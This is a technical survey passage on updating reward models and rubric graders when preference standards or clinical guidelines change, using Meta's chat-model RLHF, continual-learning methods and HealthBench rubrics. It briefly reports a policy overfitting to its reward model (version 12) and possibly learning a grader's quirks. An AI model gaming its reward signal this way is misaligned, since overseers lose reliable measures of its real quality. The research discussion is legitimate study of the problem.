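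The team trains two reward models on these preference pairs. One is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and scores each reply separately, and its scores guide the reinforcement learning. The other compares two replies and picks the better one, and the team uses it as a second check when testing a new policy.

The team then uses rejection sampling. A candidate model generates several replies to a recent prompt, the reward model scores them, and the team keeps the highest-scoring reply if it clears a threshold. The team rebuilds this dataset for every update, so the next policy trains on examples selected using the new reward model's scores.

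Policy training then starts from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's general-purpose model, rather than from the previous chat model. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, a little DPO for urgent safety and style fixes, and reinforcement learning. Candidates go through offline tests and then a seven-day trial, in which typically 10% of users get the new model and another 10% keep the current one. After deployment, the new model's conversations supply data for the next cycle. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight post-launch versions raised engagement.

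Starting again from Llama does not remove every trace of earlier policies, because their conversations become training prompts. In one experiment, the team stripped all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the reward. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, which Nie and colleagues attribute to the emojis in earlier turns of the conversations. A medical model trained on logged consultations could pick up an outdated recommendation in the same way. However, the experiment did not test a penalty for emojis, which might have prevented the increase.

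### A fresh reward model on all the data

A developer can update a reward model by training the previous one further on new labels, or by training a new one on the old and new labels together. Meta apparently did the second. Nie and colleagues report that their preference models start from Llama 3.1 70B and that they trained each dated reward model on every batch up to its date. They don't state the starting point of each dated model, but they describe no reward model that continued from an earlier one.

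They tested four of these models on four batches from late 2024. The figures below are for static data, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
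| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model scored between 72% and 75% on the newest batch in its training data, but only 55% to 62% on batches collected later. Adding a batch raised accuracy on it by 12 to 17 points, with almost no loss on the older ones. The December model scored slightly higher on the September batch than the September model had. Scores on interactive data followed the same pattern but were lower, at 61% to 67% on the newest batch and 50% to 55% on unseen ones.

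Some of the gain may be memorisation, since Nie and colleagues don't say whether they excluded each batch's test pairs from training. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because one annotator's choice is a noisy test. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair, and a reward model trained on one of their labels, chosen at random. Training raised its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% on labels chosen this way, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

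Nie and colleagues attribute the poor scores on unseen batches to distribution shift, meaning that new batches contain conversations and replies unlike the earlier ones. If annotators' tastes had been changing steadily from month to month, the September model would probably have done worse over time, but it did about as well on the December batch as on the October one. The problem therefore resembles the drifting-policy problem more than an outdated standard, and new labels under the same instructions were enough to correct it.

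### Why the older batches held up

Nie and colleagues credit their decision to keep the annotation guidelines consistent, with minimal adjustments. Annotators in December applied much the same instructions as those in September, so the new labels added cases without contradicting the old ones.

A simulation supports pooling under these conditions. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and policy training, using a large, fixed reward model in place of human judges. Training each new reward model on all the accumulated labels worked better than training it on the latest round alone or on a sample of the same size drawn from every round. Restarting the policy from its fine-tuned starting point was the most robust choice. However, the labelling standard never changed in this simulation, so old labels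 stayed as correct as when they were made.

The closest Meta came to revising a standard was over emojis. The team decided version 12 used too many, and changed both the annotation guidelines and the data mix for versions 13 to 15. Nie and colleagues report that emoji use then stabilised, but because the team made both changes together, it is impossible to tell which one worked. They don't mention relabelling older pairs. Few may have needed it. The team was already filtering generated pairs by the difference in emoji count, so the old labels probably carried little information about emojis.

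Version 12 also showed that a recently refreshed reward model can still be misleading. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, yet engagement depth fell by an estimated 2.9%. The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and set 65% as a safe upper limit for this win rate. The limit looks rough, since version 14 reached 68.1% and was among the most successful releases.

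Meta's record is good evidence that a company can retrain a large reward model about once a month and use it to improve a product. But it doesn't cover a reversal, in which the answer preferred in September is wrong by December. Engagement is also easier to measure than correctness. Meta could see within a week whether people were chatting more, but a patient's enthusiasm for an answer about inhalers is weak evidence that the advice was right.

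### Ninety old labels and ten new ones

Suppose a developer followed Meta's procedure through the British asthma revision. The pool contains 100 labels comparing a SABA alone with the combination inhaler for a newly diagnosed adult. Ninety predate the revision and favour the SABA, while the ten collected afterwards favour the combination inhaler. As in the earlier example with 10,000 labels, the older labels are the majority, so the reward model ranks the SABA first.

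| Reward model | Accuracy on the 90 old labels | Accuracy on the 10 new labels | Accuracy on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the whole pool | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Correct under the new guideline | 0% | 100% | 10% |

At Meta, steady accuracy on older batches was a sign of success. After a revision of standards, steady accuracy on the old test labels would mean that the model had not learned the revision, and a developer choosing by the pooled score would pick the outdated model. The developer needs to correct the old labels before comparing the models.

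Waiting for more data is slow. If each monthly batch added ten new labels, the two sides would be tied at the ninth batch, and the reward model would change its ranking only at the tenth.

Ordinary disagreement between annotators does much less harm than outdated labels. In Meta's three-annotator experiment, a reward model trained on all the labels, including the conflicting ones, scored 70.6% on the unanimous pairs, while one trained only on unanimous labels scored 70.9%. Random mistakes go in both directions and leave the majority view intact, but after a revision the majority view is out of date.

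*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses a more general version of this problem, in which labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input. Standard preference learning then behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. It gives too little weight to a minority with strong preferences, such as low-income students who badly need information about government grants. When guidelines are revised, the missing information is which guideline was in force when the annotator chose. A label from a doctor who considers the old treatment dangerous counts for no more than one from a doctor who slightly prefers the old treatment.

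### Dating, removing and weighting labels

The first practical step is to record which version of the standard each annotator applied. The label's date is not enough, because annotators may keep applying the old standard after a revision. People also change their answers for no good reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports on more than 400 participants who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with six of the cases repeated over three to five sessions. They changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on the harder cases. If two labels conflict, the later one may reflect a revision or just a tired annotator.

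Recording versions lets a developer discard everything collected under the old standard. Meta did something similar for a different reason when it trained Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the DPO stage relied mainly on the most recent preference batches because they better matched the answers of the model in training. In the asthma example, a cut-off at November 2024 would leave only the ten correct labels and discard the earlier labels about young children, most of which are still valid. Removing only the superseded pairs avoids that loss, but a person or a model has to check the old pairs against the new guideline.

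Weighting labels by age is a compromise. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step of the label, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels get a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ again. The same weights work for training a separate reward model.

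The choice of γ matters a great deal. Suppose the 100 asthma labels arrived one per time step, with the ten new ones last. The formula then gives these results:

| γ | New labels' share of the total weight | Total weight, in full-strength labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 10% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 19.9 |
| 0.9 | 65% | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 2.0 |

At 0.95, the value that Son and colleagues used in several of their language model experiments, the old recommendation would still outweigh the new one. A discount of 0.9 is enough to reverse this, but 100 labels on a question the revision didn't change would then count as only ten. That loss may not matter for common questions with thousands of labels, but it could leave the reward model with very little data on rare ones.

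In Son and colleagues' own experiments, the method had more new data. They trained Llama 2 7B on labels from one reward model up to a change point and from another afterwards. In one set of tests, the latest change point was step 81 of 100. When most of the labels reversed and the change was recent, ordinary DPO learned the old preference, and discounting improved accuracy by as much as 20%. With no change, the two methods performed equally well. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn the difference itself, did not meaningfully improve on ordinary DPO.

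Age is a crude guide when a revision changes only part of the advice. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tests a more selective approach on a small network that chooses among replies from 21 language models for each user. When a user's rating is surprisingly far from the network's prediction, the method lowers the network's confidence about the features of that reply and leaves the rest unchanged. Under simulated changes in taste, this beat both sliding windows and age discounts by 3 to 10 points. However, the method needs a constant supply of new ratings, and it changes which reply the network selects without retraining any language model.

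Old feedback that has become useless for one purpose can also remain useful for another. Translators at Amazon had corrected the output of older translation systems, but most of their corrections were worse than a newer model's translations. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, used the corrections only for what the model could still learn from them, mainly style. For English to Hindi, they kept about 24,000 pairs that showed the desired changes. Ordinary DPO on these pairs produced no improvement. Their own method raised the share of translations passing all seven quality checks by 14.9 points, and by 13.8 points when professional translators did the checking, although accuracy fell somewhat.

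The method makes both old translations less likely, while penalising any fall in the probability of the model's own earlier answer. That penalty makes sense when the older system was worse and the standard has stayed the same. After a clinical revision, the model's own answer may be outdated, and the penalty would keep it likely. The selection step is better suited to clinical revisions, because a developer with a new guideline knows which recommendations changed and can reduce the weight of the affected labels without discounting all the labels collected before the revision.

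## Training on new preferences without losing the old ones

Meta trained each new reward model on all the labels it had collected so far. Training the existing one further on the new labels alone would take less compute, but it risks catastrophic forgetting. Research on continual learning, in which a model learns from one dataset after another, offers several protections against this. They all assume that the old data or model is worth preserving, and researchers have mostly tested them in cases where that was true.

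### Replay, penalties and projection

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. The developer keeps some of them in a store, called a buffer, and minimises the sum of two average losses. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, write the total as

loss(θ) = E_new[ℓ(θ)] + E_buffer[ℓ(θ)]

where θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ for the loss on one example. For a reward model, ℓ would be the Bradley-Terry loss on a preference pair.

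Penalties charge the model for changing, so they need few old labels or none. Some act on the weights, adding a term such as

λ Σ Ω_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

where Ω_i is larger for weights that mattered more to the earlier task and λ sets the overall strength. Others act on the answers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CPPO*, start from an objective that rewards good answers to new prompts and penalises changed answers to old ones:

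E_new prompts[r(x, y)] − E_old prompts[KL(π ‖ π_old)]

The second term is the familiar KL penalty, with the previous policy as the reference model.

Projection works on the gradient, the list of numbers (one per weight) that shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. At every step the developer computes one gradient on new data, g_new, and another on a batch of old data, g_ref. If their dot product is positive, a step that improves the fit to the new data also improves the fit to the old, and training uses g_new unchanged. If it is zero or negative, training uses this instead:

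g_proj = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

The subtraction removes the part of the new gradient that points against the old gradient, g_ref. The remainder is at right angles to g_ref, so a small step along it should barely change the loss on the old batch.

A developer can also freeze the old reward model and train a small addition to it. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk et al., 2025) did this for robots. One simulation started with a reward model for closing a drawer and added 200 new preferences for closing it from the right-hand side. Ordinary fine-tuning on those preferences damaged the reward model so badly that a robot trained on it might push the table instead. Keeping the original weights fixed and learning only a correction, the product of two narrow matrices, largely avoided this. After a standard is revised, someone reviewing a decision from 2022 could also switch the correction off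 and score answers under the old guideline.

### HPSv3++: new labels for newer image generators

Image generators improve quickly, and a reward model trained on pictures from older ones can misjudge pictures from newer ones. *HPSv3++* (June 2026) extends an existing image reward model, HPSv3, to judge pictures from both. The team generated six pictures for each prompt with a recent model, Qwen-Image. Annotators picked the best and worst, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetic quality. After cleaning, the dataset had about 95,000 pairs for prompt-following and 117,000 for aesthetics.

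In the first of two training stages, the team took a copy of HPSv3 that already ran on a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained all its weights for one pass over 191,466 of the new pairs. At each step, they also drew a batch from the 285,000 pairs of HPSv3's original training data to compute g_ref, and applied the projection rule above. The stage took about two hours on eight H200 chips.

In stage 2 the team froze most of the reward model and trained the rest on the labelled aesthetic pairs plus unlabelled pictures from four generators of different strengths. The reward model now also estimated the generator's capability and took as input a number showing how far the generator's reinforcement learning had progressed. On unlabelled pictures, the training encouraged wider score gaps within each group, because the team had noticed that a reward model's scores are more spread out on familiar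 kinds of pictures.

| Reward model | Original data | New data: aesthetics | New data: text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, original base model | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3, newer base model | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After stage 1 (projection) | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After stage 2 | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

In stage 1, accuracy on the original data fell by 1.1 points, while accuracy on the new data rose by 7.5 points for aesthetics and 12.4 for text-following. The gains over the original HPSv3 are smaller, because changing the base model had already lowered accuracy on the new pairs. On aesthetics, stage 1 did little more than reverse that loss.

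It is also unclear how much of the retention was due to projection. The ablation does not include ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs, which might have lost five points on the original data or only one. Zhang and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on a much smaller reward model for summaries. Ordinary fine-tuning on a second set of topics cut its accuracy on the first set from 74.4% to 69.7%. Adding a penalty on changing important weights prevented about half of that loss, keeping accuracy at 72.0%. Accuracy on the second set was about 75% with or without the penalty.

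Stage 2 raised accuracy on the original data by ten points, although all its labelled pairs were new. Part of its training ranked pictures from different generators together, which probably helped on the original data because that also mixes generators. The finished model did slightly worse than HPSv3 on older benchmarks, scoring 66.0% against 66.8% on ImageReward and 70.5% against 72.2% on PickScore.

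The update also affected the results of reinforcement learning. The team trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev for 500 steps with each reward model and scored it on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for. The score fell from 0.87 to 0.83 with HPSv3 but rose from 0.87 to 0.90 with the updated reward model. On Qwen-Image itself, the two reward models produced similar results.

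HPSv3++ shows that a developer can extend a reward model to unfamiliar material in a few hours and keep nearly all of its earlier accuracy. But the new labels added to the old ones without reversing them. Annotators' preferences between pictures from older generators were still valid after Qwen-Image came out.

### Training for helpfulness after harmlessness

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, studied what happens to old preferences when their only protection is DPO's pull towards a reference model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of preference pairs in turn, using DPO and small added matrices like those in *FLoRA*. In their main example, one set rewarded helpful answers and the other harmless ones, with up to 9,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs each. They trained in both orders. As developers often do, they used the model from the end of the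 first stage as the reference model for the second.

They measured each preference with a margin, which is β times the average change from the original Llama model in the log odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which those odds rose, so 50% means no overall change.

| Training order | Tested on | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
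|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful | Harmless | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful | Helpful | −0.508 | 0.283 | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| Helpful, then harmless | Helpful | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Helpful, then harmless | Harmless | −0.362 | 0.609 | 41.1% | 59.7% |

With β = 0.3, a margin of 0.925 means that harmlessness training had raised the odds of the harmless answer about 22-fold on a typical pair. After helpfulness training, the odds were still about 11 times their original level. When the order was reversed, the odds of the helpful answer fell from about 11 times their original level to about twice, so the model forgot more of its first training, though in both orders it kept some of it.

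The averages also obscure differences between test pairs. When the model was trained on harmlessness second, its preference for the helpful answer weakened on about 61% of the pairs and strengthened on the other 39%. Bhandari and colleagues sorted the pairs by how strongly the model had preferred the right answer after stage 1. Preferences in the top quarter weakened the most, while those in the bottom quarter barely changed on average. Regression to the mean could explain some of this, since unusually high scores tend to fall, but it can't explain all of it, because with a different dataset preferences in the top quarter strengthened the most. A developer checking for forgetting should therefore include easy questions that the old model answered confidently as well as difficult ones.

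Three other pairs of objectives gave different results. Training for coherence after verbosity reduced the verbosity margin by 7%. Training for honesty after instruction-following nearly doubled the instruction-following margin, from 8.2 to 15.1, because the two objectives overlap. On a safety dataset with much starker contrasts between answers, helpfulness training raised the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9.

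Bhandari and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradients of the two objectives during stage 2. The average cosine in each of the eight runs fell between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were almost exactly at right angles. In the run with an average of −0.007, the helpfulness margin fell by 69%. At that cosine, the projection rule would remove only 0.7% of the new gradient's length, so it would probably have done little to prevent the drop. However, the team took only five to eight measurements per run, covering only the added matrices and a fixed batch of old data, and small conflicts could add up over hundreds of steps. They suggest that the forgetting came from indirect drift or from no longer training on the old examples, which replay would address more directly.

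### How researchers built the benchmarks

Continual learning from human preferences began as a separate topic with two methods from 2023 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues motivated CPPO with the COVID-19 pandemic, when government policies and public opinion changed from one stage to the next and models needed to change too. Their benchmark changes the subject matter instead of policies or opinions. It splits a collection of Reddit posts, with human judgements of their summaries, into posts about relationships and posts about 28 other subjects, such as books and cooking. A model learns to summarise the relationship posts first and the others afterwards. The final CPPO model scored 3.21 on a reference reward model, while a model retrained on both parts together scored 2.67. However, the retrained model used ordinary PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that was unstable in these experiments.

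*COPR* (2024) trains a model on three tasks in sequence: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and completing film reviews in a positive tone. For each task, the method calculates the optimal policy with the formula used in the asthma calculation, taking the previous policy as the reference model. It then trains the model towards that optimum while replaying a few old examples, typically 5%, and keeping the model close to the earlier optimum on them. The average score over the three tasks was 0.774, or 0.700 without the constraint on old examples. Retraining on everything would have given about 0.786. Keeping more old data raised the score only slightly, from 0.764 with 1% to 0.784 with 10%. In another version of the paper, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) also divided a question-answering dataset with 18 subjects, from baking to physics, into three parts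 for the model to learn in turn.

None of these benchmarks requires a model to give up an old preference. CPPO's derivation explicitly depends on this, because it assumes that the old and new reward models give about the same scores on old prompts. Bhandari and colleagues checked their helpful and harmless data for pairs with flipped labels and found none, and fewer than 1% of the prompts appeared in both sets.

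The usual measure of forgetting also treats any drop in performance on an old task as a loss. For each old task, it subtracts the current score from the best earlier one. If a model gave the 2017 asthma advice 98% of the time and now gives it 2% of the time, its forgetting score is 0.96, close to the worst possible result. A developer who tuned the strength of the protection to minimise this number would preserve the outdated advice about the blue inhaler.

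### When the old preferences are wrong

Continual learning researchers have known about this problem for some time. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) notes that researchers had rarely studied cases where the correct label for the same input changes, such as when a reward function changes. In such cases, a developer can choose to have the model forget the earlier labels or remember both versions. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2021) points out that replay may use examples of outdated concepts that contradict the current ones.

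A model with two weights is enough to show what projection does to a revision. Suppose the gradient on data labelled under the old standard is (1, 0), and the gradient on data labelled under the revised one is (−0.8, 0.6). The −0.8 is the part that would reverse the old standard, and the 0.6 is something new that doesn't conflict with it. HPSv3++ projects only when the dot product is zero or negative. Here it is −0.8, so the rule applies:

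g_proj = (−0.8, 0.6) − (−0.8 / 1) × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6)

Projection removes all of the update that would reverse the old preference and keeps the part that adds something new. If the new gradient had been (0.8, 0.6), which agrees with the old standard, the rule would have left it unchanged. In the asthma example, a reward model trained this way might learn to reward advice about inhaler technique while still giving the SABA the higher score.

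The result is even worse when a label flips. One label pushes the difference between the two scores up and the other pushes it down, so their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and projecting one against the other leaves zero.

Replay does better, but only if someone updates the buffer. Ashrafee and colleagues work out the combined gradient when a fraction α of the affected examples in the buffer is up to date:

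g = (1 + α) g_new + (1 − α) g_old

With the same two gradients, it comes out as follows:

| Share of affected buffer examples updated | Combined gradient | Effect on the old standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 0.6) | Slightly reinforced |
| 10% | (0.02, 0.66) | Almost unchanged |
| 50% | (−0.7, 0.9) | Reversed |
| All | (−1.6, 1.2) | Reversed most strongly |

A developer who waits for new data to displace the old would stay near the top of this table. Many replay methods replace stored examples at random, and Ashrafee and colleagues show that this removes few of the outdated ones. If a buffer holds 5,000 examples spread evenly over ten classes, 500 new examples of one class would displace only about 50 of its 500 old ones. They also found that larger buffers worsened the damage when the data changed, although such buffers help when it stays the same.

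Training with a KL penalty towards the old policy is subject to the 50% limit calculated in the asthma example. COPR would have the same target, and its constraint on replayed examples would pull the model back towards the old 98.2%.

Resistance to the revision can also increase as training succeeds. In the gradient that Son and colleagues derive for DPO, a pair has more weight the more strongly the model's preference contradicts its label, and the same is true of the Bradley-Terry loss. When a reward model scores the response labeled as better 4 points above the other, the pair has a weight of 0.018. When it scores that response 4 points below the other, the weight is 0.982, about 55 times as much. Outdated pairs in a buffer therefore have the most influence once the model has learned the new guideline. Under projection, they come to dominate g_ref, and only the direction of g_ref affects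 the result.

In a large dataset, projection may do less harm than the two-weight example suggests. HPSv3++ drew old pairs in batches of about 16 across its eight chips. If 1% of the old pairs were outdated, only about 15% of those batches would contain one, and the rest would not specifically block the revision. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect. Researchers could do so by adapting Bhandari and colleagues' design: they would flip the labels on some of the first dataset's pairs, put the flipped pairs in the second dataset, and repeat the training with and without each protection.

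HPSv3++'s label filter would also be risky after a revision. It discarded a human label if the label conflicted with both the old HPSv3 and a general vision-language model, which is a reasonable way to catch mistakes for pictures. But a doctor's label that follows the 2024 asthma guideline could easily conflict with both an outdated reward model and a language model pretrained on the 2017 advice, so the filter would remove some of the labels most important to the update.

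### Protecting only what the revision left alone

Developers don't have to protect all the old data. They can choose which examples to use when computing g_ref for the projection rule, limit a penalty on changed answers to a chosen set of prompts, and leave outdated pairs out of a replay buffer. If they compute g_ref only from advice that is still valid and get (0, 1), its dot product with the revised gradient is 0.6. Because this is positive, the projection rule leaves the revised gradient unchanged, including the part that reverses the old advice.

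But valid and outdated advice will usually overlap. Young children still get a SABA alongside regular ICS, so training on their pairs may push some of the same weights as the old advice for adults. Suppose the gradient on the children's pairs is (0.8, 0.6). Its dot product with the revised gradient is −0.28, and projecting the revised gradient gives (−0.576, 0.768). The update keeps 72% of the reversal and protects the children's regimen, which seems a reasonable compromise.

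Ashrafee and colleagues tested selective protection on images. When their system detects that a class of images has changed, it deletes the stored examples of that class, replaces them with newly labelled ones, and leaves the other classes alone. This was nearly as accurate as retraining on a full set of new labels for the changed classes, and it required far less labelling and computation.

However, their detector would miss a revised guideline. It compares a model's uncertainty about stored and incoming pictures, so it depends on the pictures looking different. After the asthma revision, patients ask the same questions in the same words, and only the right answer has changed. The developer has to use the guideline to sort the examples, which is difficult when a prompt doesn't mention age.

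The developer also has to keep the old data. Zhang and colleagues assume that a developer may not have access to it, for example when adapting a model that someone else trained. Without the old pairs, the developer has nothing to sort and can only protect the old preferences by keeping the new model close to the old one. The developer could still write new prompts that the revision clearly doesn't affect, such as questions about eight-year-olds, and penalize the new model only when its answers to those prompts differ from the old model's.

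Excluding outdated pairs stops them from reinforcing the old advice, but the model still needs new labels that favour the new advice, including some for patients just above and just below the age limit.

CPPO partly automates the same idea. For each sampled answer, it balances protecting old behavior against new learning, based on the current reward model's score and the policy's probability of giving that answer. If an answer is common but scores badly, CPPO weakens the protection for it and strengthens the new learning. With a corrected reward model, "prescribe a blue inhaler alone" would be such an answer for an adult, and nobody would have to list the affected prompts for the policy. But Zhang and colleagues also train the reward model continually, with a penalty for changing weights that were important to its earlier training. If that penalty preserves the old score for the blue inhaler,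 CPPO will keep protecting the old answer.

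## Writing the standard as text that graders and models read

Preference labels record a standard only indirectly, through thousands of separate choices, so a developer has to find the outdated ones after a revision. Alternatively, the developer can keep the standard as text that a language model, the grader, reads each time it scores an answer. Ideally, when the guideline changes, someone only has to edit the text for the grader to score the next answer under the new guideline, without relabeling old pairs or retraining a reward model. The earlier text remains available for scoring a decision from 2022.

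### From written criteria to a reward

Medicine has one of the largest collections of such text. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer questions about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The list of criteria for one conversation is called a rubric. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and that a grader marks it as met or not met.

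Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal. For a prompt x and an answer y, their reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls have a weight of 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding the mistake. In another version the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

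The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and using GPT-4o mini as the grader. One experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. With the single-mark version, the policy scored 34.8% using the physicians' rubrics and 35.9% using rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers. The policy scored 23.9% when the grader had no rubric and 31.7% when it had only a reference answer. GPT-4o mini also marked the final tests, so part of the improvement may come from learning that grader's quirks. That is less likely to explain the gains on multiple-choice science questions, where rubric training improved scores by up to 7% in relative terms.

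### One changed criterion

The asthma revision shows the effect that editing a rubric can have. Suppose a family doctor asks what to prescribe for a 30-year-old with newly diagnosed asthma, infrequent wheeze and normal lung function. The rubric and both answers below are invented, but the weights come from Gunjal and colleagues. The rubric contains the 2017 treatment criterion or the 2024 one, but not both.

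| Criterion | Weight | Answer A (SABA alone) | Answer B (combination inhaler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: recommends a SABA alone | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| 2024: recommends an as-needed combination inhaler | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains inhaler technique | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Explains when to seek urgent help | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Discusses triggers | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| **Score with the 2017 criterion** | | **0.89** | **0.37** |
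| **Score with the 2024 criterion** | | **0.52** | **0.74** |

Changing one line of the written standard reverses the ranking. By contrast, with the pool of 90 old labels and ten new ones, the reward model kept preferring the SABA until the new labels outnumbered the old.

The reversal depends on the other criteria, though. If answer A had also discussed triggers and answer B had only named the inhaler, A would still win under the 2024 rubric, by 0.63 to 0.37, despite recommending the wrong treatment. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory for this reason. The paper's own scoring gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of 30 criteria, but a thorough answer with the wrong inhaler could easily pass that threshold. To guarantee that the right inhaler wins, the treatment criterion in the asthma rubric would need a weight above 1.7, the total of the other three.

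When the grader gives a single overall mark, the developer has less control over these trade-offs. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines comparisons in which the criteria conflict and the rubric has no rule for weighing them, so either answer could win. GPT-6.1 Sol did not state the assumption needed to justify its verdict in 29.8% of the confirmed conflicts. A revision that changes a field's priorities, such as how much convenience matters relative to the risk of a severe attack, therefore has to change the weights or the instructions for combining criteria as well as the criteria.

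### Finding every affected criterion

Suppose the 2017 rubric had also contained a pitfall, with a weight of 0.9, for prescribing an inhaled corticosteroid to someone with infrequent symptoms. If the developer updates the treatment criterion but overlooks the pitfall, the rubric both rewards and penalises prescribing an inhaler that contains a corticosteroid. Answer A now scores 0.64 and answer B 0.56, so the SABA answer still scores higher.

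Mistakes like this are easy to make because most criteria each apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria it used (85%) were specific to one conversation. At a minute each, checking all 48,562 criteria in HealthBench would take about 800 hours. A language model could do a first pass, but it would have to read each criterion with its conversation, since "recommends a SABA" may be right for an eight-year-old but wrong for an adult.

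A few criteria name the guideline version they rely on. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench rubric for an emergency physician's question about resuscitation. One criterion requires the answer to state that compression depth has "no changes in the 2023 update". A text search would find that criterion, but many others probably depend on guidelines without naming them. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built on conversations that medical professionals started. They found that about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions had direct support in a guideline or similar document.

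Storing each criterion with the evidence that supports it would make the criteria affected by a revision much easier to trace. According to *GAPS* (2025), HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence. The method in *GAPS* generates criteria automatically from guidelines. A developer using such a method could look up every criterion derived from a changed passage and regenerate it.

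Automatic regeneration could also remove good criteria that deliberately depart from a guideline. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. Her doctor recognised that one of her drugs was causing the swelling, replaced that drug and reduced her diuretic. OpenEvidence, a service that bases its answers on guidelines and other authoritative documents, recommended increasing the diuretic. A criterion based on the doctor's reasoning would be correct for this patient even though no guideline passage supports it.

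Another way to avoid the search is to write criteria that never need editing. One of the reusable criteria in *Health-SCORE* (2026) requires answers "according to the latest clinical guidelines". It names no version, so it stays valid after every revision. But unless someone also supplies the guideline, the grader has to rely on the recommendation stored in its weights, which in medical models is often the old one. Generic criteria also worked less well in Gunjal and colleagues' training experiments, because they missed what mattered for a particular prompt.

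Kaul and Khurshid's analysis of HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, shows that relying on a grader's medical knowledge is risky. One broad criterion requires an answer to contain no factually incorrect information. Pairs of clinicians checked 5,105 answers against it, and in 451 cases both found an error. GPT-4.1 passed 246 of those 451 answers (55%). The clinicians disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the full set, so their verdicts are not a perfect reference. A grader needs much less medical knowledge to check whether an answer recommends a named inhaler.

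### Does the grader follow the text?

Even a specific criterion has no effect if the grader ignores it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 graders follow the answer key they are given. For each question, they made a second key by replacing the correct answer with a false one, and wrote candidate answers to match each key. A grader that follows its key should accept the matching candidate and reject the other. Half the tests call for acceptance, so a grader that accepted everything would score 50%.

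Some replacements were plausible alternatives, and others were random answers of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. These are the results for science questions:

| Grader | Original key | Plausible replacement | Original key | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 78.8% | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 91.7% | 72.6% | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.2% | 95.7% | 99.0% | 85.2% |
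| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 77.1% | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.4% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 95.3% |

(The two original-key columns differ because each test had its own set of false candidate answers for the grader to reject.)

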